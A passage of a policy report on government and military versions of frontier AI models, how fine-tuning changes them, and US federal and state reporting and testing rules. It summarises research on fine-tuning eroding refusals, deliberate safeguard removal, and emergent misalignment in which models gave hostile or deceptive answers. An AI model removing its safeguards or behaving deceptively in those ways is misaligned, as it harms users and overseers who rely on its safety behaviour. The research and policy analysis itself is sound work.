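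The blogger thezvi had written that Claude Gov ran with external classifiers, which is consistent with the court's finding if those classifiers only score prompts. The finding also means that any refusal a Claude Gov user sees comes from the model's training or its instructions. Mistakes in fine-tuning matter more on Claude Gov because it lacks the commercial product's filter, which might catch a dangerous answer that the model should have refused to give.

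The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that deployed Claude models don't change on their own and that Anthropic can't patch them remotely like ordinary software. To correct a mistake, Anthropic must train a new model and have the customer install it in place of the old one. Before each new model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and compare its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this evaluation. The Pentagon therefore tests each new Claude model afresh, whatever Anthropic calls it. Most of the court's account rests on Anthropic's sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut.

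Even a specially trained model is limited by gaps in its training and testing. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained or tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. A lower refusal rate on military topics would not make the model reliable at that task.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports that before Claude Gov, agencies could use the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku models through Amazon's cloud. As far as anyone has described it, only the hosting was new. In 2025, a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but a model trained for the public may not be able to tell the agency's staff from anyone else. Anthropic worked with the government and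 other companies to fix the problem. It could have done so by adjusting filters, without training a new model.

It is hard to tell from the product names whether a government version is a different model. Claude Gov is a set of fine-tuned models, while Claude for Government is a platform, and the Fable 5.1 available on it appears to be the commercial model in an approved cloud. A purchase record that mentions "Claude for government use" could refer to either Claude Gov or Claude for Government.

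### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for government

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 as a version of ChatGPT with new hosting, which let agencies run it in their own Microsoft cloud. It had many of the features of OpenAI's product for businesses.

Its military successor, ChatGPT Mil, is harder to classify. In August 2026, the Department of War announced it as "a familiar commercial experience" and "tailored to warfighter needs". The department listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs as its tools. A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions and reference files that a user attaches to the model, so building one does not change the model's weights.

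Officials' accounts to Tucker are compatible with ChatGPT Mil having the same weights as the commercial model. A defense official said that the developers had engineered it "to be separate from the commercial model", which could suggest new weights, but the official was explaining that controlled information needs a separate computing environment. A former official said the work consisted of finding computers, managing users and their data, and satisfying two security agencies. The National Security Agency's part included looking for ways the model might escape its environment.

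In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised safeguards "at the model and platform level" that would support all lawful uses. Model-level safeguards are usually refusals and other trained behavior, which the public ChatGPT also has, so the phrase is weak evidence that the model was changed. OpenAI's promise not to train on users' data covers only its "public or commercial models", which leaves room for it to train a separate government model on that data, though there is no sign that it has. ChatGPT Mil is best classed as new hosting, possibly with changed safeguards.

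Google's product on GenAI.mil is Gemini for Government. When the portal launched, 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* reported that it appeared to be a custom chatbot interface for Gemini. That also suggests new hosting, although the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls the product "the War Department's version of Gemini", which may mean only an approved login.

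The third product, Grok for Government, offers fast and expert reasoning modes, customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" that store an office's methods, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. A company could add all of these service features without fine-tuning a model. But xAI, its developer, said when it won its Pentagon award that it would build custom models for national security customers and make them available in classified environments, according to Mathews (2025), *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Nobody has shown publicly that Grok for Government is one of these custom models.

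Semafor reported that Google and xAI agreed to remove some "model-level restrictions." Their products are therefore more likely than ChatGPT Mil to include changed safeguards or fine-tuned behavior, but the report doesn't show which of these changes was made.

About 1.7 million people had used the portal by the end of August, so even a small change in how often its models refuse or make mistakes would affect many people. The military's other AI systems are harder to find out about. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief said users of the Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster. He was describing models on classified networks and gave no technical details. Vincent calls the new models "military-tuned" and "government-tuned" but does not report any training, and she notes that suppliers and deployment methods differ between classified and unclassified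 systems. A ChatGPT with ordinary weights on GenAI.mil is therefore little evidence about the ChatGPT in Maven, where a company would have more reason to reduce refusals.

None of these products is known to have been trained from scratch for government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) claimed that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to provide "custom models" to national security customers. Anthropic's custom models are fine-tuned copies of Claude.

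### Open-weight models that others can change

The Pentagon or a contractor can make any of the first four kinds of change to an open-weight model such as Nvidia's Nemotron. They can also leave out the filters the developer recommends, and the developer can't withdraw the model later.

Defense contractors already fine-tune AI models for military use. In November 2024, Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open Llama 3 model that Scale AI had fine-tuned on material including military doctrine and the law of war. Meta had approved the military use of its models.

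In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), FitzGerald and colleagues at the start-up EdgeRunner AI describe fine-tuning OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, on most of their tests of military knowledge, and it lost little of its general ability. The company wrote those tests itself, so the comparison warrants some caution. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning can add considerable specialist skill to a model that its original developer tested for other purposes.

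OpenAI had tried to anticipate such changes. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger model in the same family, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the modified model was still less capable in those fields than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for an open model because it covers changes other people may make to the weights as well as the version the developer releases. But its results become outdated as training methods improve, and it did not cover the data that a military customer might add.

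### What experiments show about fine-tuning and refusals

The companies haven't published before-and-after comparisons of their government models. Academic and company researchers have found in many experiments on commercial and open models that fine-tuning can weaken safety behavior even when nobody intends it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on common instructions and answers that were not designed to be harmful, then gave the models a few hundred harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from about 5 percent to about 30 percent, and Llama 2's rose from under 1 percent to about 16 percent. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced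 these increases but did not eliminate them. Both models are now old, and another model graded the answers, so the exact figures would not carry over to a current model.

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave hostile or deceptive answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, the team reported rates as high as 50 percent in some models.

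In the same experiment, the broader bad behavior almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A developer training a model to find weaknesses in enemy networks would probably make the purpose just as clear. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behavior. But someone has to notice the problem first, which would require testing the model with questions well outside the subject of its training.

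Other researchers have reduced refusals on purpose. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* (2026) that training on a single prompt weakened safety behavior in 15 open models, which kept most of their usefulness. The share of harmful requests that gpt-oss-20b answered rose from 13 to 93 percent in a test covering 44 categories, most of them unrelated to the training prompt. This is strong evidence of what someone with the weights could do, but much weaker evidence of what a cautious developer's fine-tuning would do by accident.

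The most directly relevant study, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald et al., 2026), is also by EdgeRunner AI. Military veterans wrote questions that soldiers might reasonably ask, and some public models refused nearly all of them. After EdgeRunner altered the weights of its own military model, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2 percent on average. The company has an interest in this result because it sells to the military and argues for models that never refuse. Its finding about unnecessary refusals is still plausible, and it explains why the Pentagon might want OpenAI's "Mission Models" to refuse rarely. It is harder to remove those refusals while keeping the ones that guard against real danger, and an overall refusal rate can't show whether a developer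 has done so.

### A hypothetical fine-tuning run

A standard approximation gives the computation that training needs:

computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses to process a given token. The factor of 6 comes from about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight.

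Suppose a developer trains a base model with 500 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^14), or 3 × 10^26 operations. The developer then fine-tunes a copy for an intelligence agency on 5 billion tokens, roughly the text of 7.5 million short reports. That takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^9), or 1.5 × 10^22 operations, which is 0.005 percent of the computation used to train the base model.

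If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips would need about 87 days to train the base model, while 1,000 chips could finish the fine-tuning in under 11 hours. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $625 million for the base model and about $31,000 for the fine-tuning. The approximation leaves out some computation, particularly when the developer uses reinforcement learning, because the model must also generate many practice answers to be scored. Even if the fine-tuning took ten times as much computation, it would use only about 0.05% as much as the original training run.

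Such a small run can matter because the base model already learned chemistry, programming and Arabic from its 100 trillion tokens, and the fine-tuning only has to change when and how the model uses them. Developers normally instill refusals with a comparatively small amount of training at the end, and a similarly small amount can undo it. Qi, Panda and colleagues offered a partial explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). In the models they studied, safety training had mostly changed the first few words of an answer, where a model begins either to refuse or to help.

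Five billion tokens is far more data than the published experiments used. If Betley's 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, they came to 3 million tokens. Training the hypothetical model on that many would take 9 × 10^18 operations, about 1/1,700 of the agency's run, and the computing would cost less than $20 at the same price. Fine-tuning on all 5 billion tokens could still leave the refusals almost intact if the data were harmless translations and the developer mixed in enough safety examples. A tester could learn very little from the amount of computation about how the training had changed the model, and would need to know what was in the data and try the finished model.

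## Federal reporting and testing of AI training in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the only federal rule that would have required US developers to report the training of frontier models. The requirement depended on how much computation a company used and had no exception for defense customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had made the reporting requirement permanent. The federal testing programs that followed are voluntary for developers.

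### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so (Federal Register, 2023). Examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding and exploiting software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so removing filters for a military customer would not have changed its status.

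Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

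The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defense. The act allows the government to demand reports from companies and inspect their records. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, contrasted this defense law with the broader worries behind the order, such as discrimination and lost jobs. That mismatch matters much less for a model built for the military, because reporting on such a model serves the act's purpose.

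Section 4.2 did not exempt work done for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The omission was probably deliberate, because Section 4.1, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-teaming, made an exception for AI used as part of a national security system. That exception could have indirectly affected reporting, because companies were to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidelines. A developer might have argued that it did not have to report tests of a copy inside an intelligence system, but it would still have had to report the training and who held the weights.

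The duty to report who held the weights could have applied even to government versions that differ from commercial models only in their hosting, because another organization may hold the weights once a company copies a model into a classified data center.

### The proposed quarterly reports

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, first collected information through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for a permanent system of quarterly reports. Companies would have emailed the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions on the order's three subjects and on any other risks to national security, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting a run, a company would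 have had to file for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

This proposal did not exempt defense work either. The bureau justified the whole rule by the needs of military suppliers. It expected manufacturers to build these models into military equipment and devices for intercepting signals, where an unreliable model could cause injuries or deaths, so the government needed to know how developers trained and tested them. Exempting models made for the Pentagon would have left out some of the cases that worried the bureau most.

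The proposal provided no channel for classified information, and a company cannot describe a secret project in an ordinary email. The bureau could have solved this later, since it had left open how companies would answer its questions. The duty also probably would not have covered a model that the Pentagon trained itself, because the rule was written for companies and individuals.

The public would not have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense.

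### The threshold applied to a fine-tuned copy

The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposed rule covered any training run that used more than that. The rule's definition of a training run expressly included fine-tuning. This could cause the rule to cover fewer government versions rather than more, because the fine-tuning would count as a separate run with its own small total.

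The hypothetical developer from the previous section used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its base model and 1.5 × 10^22 to fine-tune a copy for an intelligence agency.

| What counts toward the threshold | Operations | Share of the threshold | Above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning alone | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.015 percent | No |
| The fine-tuning and the base model's training | 3.00015 × 10^26 | About 300 percent | Yes |

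If only the fine-tuning counted, the developer could train the copy on 33 trillion tokens before it had to report the run. That is a third as many tokens as it used for the base model, and far more than the 5 billion in the agency's files.

The order's wording fits the second method better, since the copy's weights result from both rounds of training. Under the proposed rule, the fine-tuning would not have triggered a notification. The bureau might still have learned of it, because the developer would have had to report the base model and then answer questions about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models. But that would have required the bureau to ask at the right time and the developer to include the classified copy in its answer.

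Counting each run separately also makes the threshold easier to avoid. If the developer had trained its base model in four stages of 7.5 × 10^25 operations, it could have claimed that none was reportable. The proposal did not specify whether companies had to add stages together.

Counting the original model's training compute along with the fine-tuning compute has a different drawback. A small defense contractor that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a very large open-weight model would have had to report, as would every hobbyist who did the same. Most of those reports would have been worthless, but the government would have learned from a few of them about military copies that even the original developer didn't know existed.

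In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. The objection is sound for fine-tuning, because a training run far below the reporting threshold can train a model to stop refusing requests. Thresholds are more useful for identifying the few companies that can train frontier models. The bureau estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

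### Revocation and what remained

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, as AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) shows, and no final rule followed.

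The revocation ended Commerce's instructions but did not repeal the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the act, a president could order a new survey of AI developers without a new law. The January 2024 survey shows that Commerce can act on such an order within about three months.

Nothing binding had replaced the order by the autumn of 2026. In October, KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law broadly regulating the development or use of AI. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the government as largely trusting the industry to police itself.

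### Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All four developers that won Pentagon agreements in 2025 now let a civilian agency test their models.

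CAISI tests models before their public release and sometimes afterwards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so its results should hold for a government version that differs only in having fewer filters. They should hold less reliably for a fine-tuned version like Claude Gov.

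CAISI's announcement does not mention government versions of models, and it describes the office as the industry's main contact for testing "commercial AI systems". The agreements do support testing in classified environments, but even an ordinary commercial model can require one. For example, testers would need a secure room to question it about nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are secret. The agreements may well allow CAISI to test a model like Claude Gov, but nothing in the announcement suggests that a developer has to offer one or tell CAISI that it has made one.

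CAISI is also in a weak position to insist. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, and Congress has not given it a permanent legal basis. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, left after four days. White House officials had reportedly been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

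Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the critics' concern is more serious for government versions of AI models, because the president also commands the military that buys them and has an interest in a favorable result.

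### The National Security Agency's classified benchmark

The administration gave a larger role to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

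An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. Trump had it withdrawn over concerns that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not publish it, explain the tests or say when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

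This approach avoids the arithmetic problem of the 2023 order because the NSA looks at what a model can do. A copy that took eleven hours to fine-tune could qualify as easily as one that took three months to train. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so fine-tuning a copy to answer every question about nerve agents would not make it qualify.

The 30-day period also suits commercial products better than government ones. A developer that sells a new model has a release date, and the government can ask to see the model before then. A copy made for a single agency may never go to anyone else, so there may be no release date from which to count back 30 days. The agency will have access to the copy, but nobody has to tell other parts of the government about it.

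### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The accord contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). His administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

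The law firm points out that such promises can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. This could matter for commercial products, but it is likely to matter less for a model on a secret network, because a company cannot promise an outside auditor access to it.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. The group will review how agencies learn about AI breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter also proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.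 Its recommendations are due within 120 days, in early 2027.

Such a duty would be a considerable change from voluntary promises, but it would cover incidents rather than training. The government would hear about a badly fine-tuned copy only after something had gone wrong. It might not hear even then, because when a model gives an analyst a dangerous answer after its developer trained it not to refuse, there has been no breach and nobody has bypassed its safeguards.

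Clayton's vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member of the group. Their knowledge of classified systems would help in designing a duty that works for those systems. But they also represent the main customers for government versions of AI models, and will help decide whether to recommend more scrutiny of their own suppliers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is the only one of the group's four leaders who heads an agency that regulates business. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

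### The case for a duty that includes defense work

Suppose CAISI thoroughly tests a new commercial model in March, and in April the developer fine-tunes a copy for an intelligence agency. CAISI's results may no longer apply to that copy, but CAISI can't know this unless someone tells it. Only the developer and the agency are sure to know about the change, and both want the copy in use. A reporting duty would give at least one other office a chance to ask what had changed and who had tested the new version.

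Such a reporting duty would work better if it applied whenever a developer delivered a copy of a frontier model with changed weights to a federal customer, rather than depending on how much computation the developer used. The report could name the original model, describe the kind of data used and list the tests the developer had repeated, but it would not need to include the data. Executive Order 14409 would not prevent this. It rules out using its testing framework as authority for mandatory licenses, permits or approval before release, but does not mention reporting.

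Reports on training could reveal secrets. If a developer reports that it fine-tuned a model on a rare dialect, a reader may be able to guess whom the agency is listening to. A complete list of the intelligence agencies' models would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. These risks are good reasons to classify the reports, limit who reads them, and perhaps omit the subject of the training in the most sensitive cases. The case for having no reports is weaker, since government agencies already share more sensitive secrets with each other.

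People outside government could also check the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA's double role in setting the cyber threshold and judging which models cross it. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. The same centers could examine fine-tuned copies. However, they work under Pentagon contracts, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon, which is the customer, than of the developers.

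A second objection is that the work would duplicate what the Pentagon already does. The federal court in California found that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model, but those tests might not reveal that a model had become more willing to help with a biological weapon if its military users had no reason to ask for such help. Where the tests overlap, the developer could submit the same results to both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The two departments have experience sharing this kind of information, because Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already conducts industry surveys at the Pentagon's request.

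Clayton and Trump argued for speed. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier to deal with dangers from adversaries. This is a stronger argument against making companies wait for approval than against making them report. Under the 2024 proposal, companies could have continued training while they answered the bureau's questions. The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is about two months' work for one person.

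Fine-tuning would make advance reporting harder, because an agency might need a fine-tuned copy within days during a crisis, and the developer could hardly have announced it six months earlier. Developers could instead report within, say, 30 days of delivery. Some copies would then be in use before anyone outside the agency had heard of them, but that is true of all of them today.

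## State laws on frontier developers and federal contract work

California, New York and Illinois have passed the kind of binding rules that the federal government dropped in 2025. All three laws require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models and tell a state office about serious incidents. None exempts a developer because its customer is the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. But all three make exceptions for federal work, and federal secrecy rules would keep much information about a classified model from state officials.

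California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It took effect in January 2026. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before the act took effect, through an amendment that became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative database LegiPlex (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) (Digital Policy Alert, *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

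### Who the laws cover and how they count computation

All three laws define a "frontier developer" as a person or company that trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The four companies that won Pentagon agreements in 2025 all have revenue far above that threshold.

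The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts operations from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois copied this wording. The proposed federal reporting rule took the opposite approach to later modifications. In the hypothetical case, the intelligence agency's copy is also a frontier model, because state law adds its fine-tuning to the base model's training, which was already at three times the threshold.

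California and New York count someone as a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so a defense contractor that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron is not covered. The Illinois definition is worded more loosely but most naturally means the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law also excludes companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models. That would leave out Amazon and Palantir in the hypothetical case. The states therefore won't hear about military copies made by anyone other than the original developer.

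A federal agency that trained its own model would have no duties under the New York and Illinois laws, because both define a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organization. California's act has no such definition, but a state cannot regulate the Pentagon directly.

New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a developer fine-tuned the agency's copy in San Francisco and Amazon ran it in Virginia, that copy might fall outside the law even though the public version was sold in New York.

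### What companies must publish and report

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Required | Required | Required, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
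| Summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Normally every three months, to the emergency management agency |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
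| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A transparency report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Most of this is marketing material for a commercial chatbot, but the list of languages may be the most sensitive fact about a copy of the model that translates intercepted messages in a rare dialect.

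Large developers must also follow their own published frameworks. A company that promised to test every significantly changed model and then skipped the tests on a government version could face a penalty in any of the three states, once the framework duty applies there. Under the California law, only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. The maximum is $1 million, which the legislature cut from $10 million, and it is small beside a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The publicity might harm a company more than the fine. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown he is willing to sue over how a company develops and tests models, as well as how it sells them. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a lawsuit in November that accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate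 safeguards and monitoring.

The Illinois audit could become the first independent check on whether developers test their government versions as promised. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. For classified material, however, the auditor would need a security clearance and the agency's permission, which Illinois cannot grant.

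### Delivery to an agency as "deployment"

A developer must produce a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An intelligence agency is a third party in the ordinary sense, and the definition has no exception for a single customer or a secret one. Copying weights into a classified data center for the agency's analysts to use is therefore deployment, even if the public never sees the model.

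A military supplier could try to use one exception, under which giving someone a model for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deploying it. Illinois also includes researching the model. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment includes a task to test, evaluate and refine its Mission Models, so OpenAI could argue that it supplies them mainly for evaluation. That argument would be good during a month of trials with made-up data, but much weaker once staff relied on the models for daily work, even if the project were still a prototype under the contract.

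None of the laws defines a substantial modification, but a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new report. A copy that the developer retrained to refuse less may need no report if the framework counts only gains in dangerous capabilities, but it needs one if changes in refusals also count. The company can choose the test that suits it, but it must publish the test and apply it to government customers too, unless the published text says otherwise.

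Hosting a model in a new environment does not change its weights, so it does not create a modified version. Changes to safeguards are harder to classify, because the laws define a frontier model by its training, and a filter that runs outside the model is not part of that training. On that reading, Anthropic could supply Mythos to an agency without Fable's filters and would not have to file a new report. A model that a company trained for government from the start would clearly be new. The disputed cases are therefore fine-tuning that changes a model's behavior and training on government data.

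### The exceptions for federal work

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" leaves out risks from lawful federal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies may redact published documents for national security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Yes | No | No |
| The act has its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

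All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

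The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that all three laws have the same exclusion. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion among the amendments that narrowed SB 53 before it passed.

The exclusion covers risks from the government's lawful activities, such as a military strike planned with a model's help that kills 60 people. It does not obviously cover every risk from a model that the government uses. If foreign spies stole the agency's copy from the developer's own servers and used it to design a biological weapon, the harm would not come from a lawful federal activity, so the developer would still have to consider that possibility in its risk assessment. A company could argue that the exclusion covers any danger from a model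 in lawful government service, but the legislature could have exempted government models in a few words and did not.

The word "lawful" is also hard to apply. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful federal operations, but a state emergency office has no practical way to find out whether a classified operation was lawful. In most cases the state would have to take the federal government's word.

The redaction clauses let a developer redact its published documents to protect "the national security of the United States" or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. It might then report publicly that it had deployed a modified version of its model to a federal customer and had withheld the languages and intended uses. Congress and the public would still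 learn that a second version existed.

These clauses let a company redact only the documents it publishes, not the confidential summaries and incident reports it sends to the state. The drafters may have thought that confidentiality made redactions unnecessary, but sending classified information to an office without the clearances to receive it would still be illegal.

Section 5(d) of California's SB 53 makes the act inapplicable "to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a frontier developer and "a federal government entity". The Pentagon and a developer could therefore remove some California duties, without an act of Congress, by agreeing to secrecy terms that strictly conflict with them. The New York and Illinois laws have no similar provision.

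The word "strictly" should limit this exception. It most naturally means that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the state law. A public report would strictly conflict with a contract that forbids the developer to reveal that the agency has a model. If the contract only requires the agency's approval before publication, no conflict arises until the agency refuses. The exception also applies only "to the extent" of the conflict, so a ban on publication would not excuse the developer from testing the model as its framework requires.

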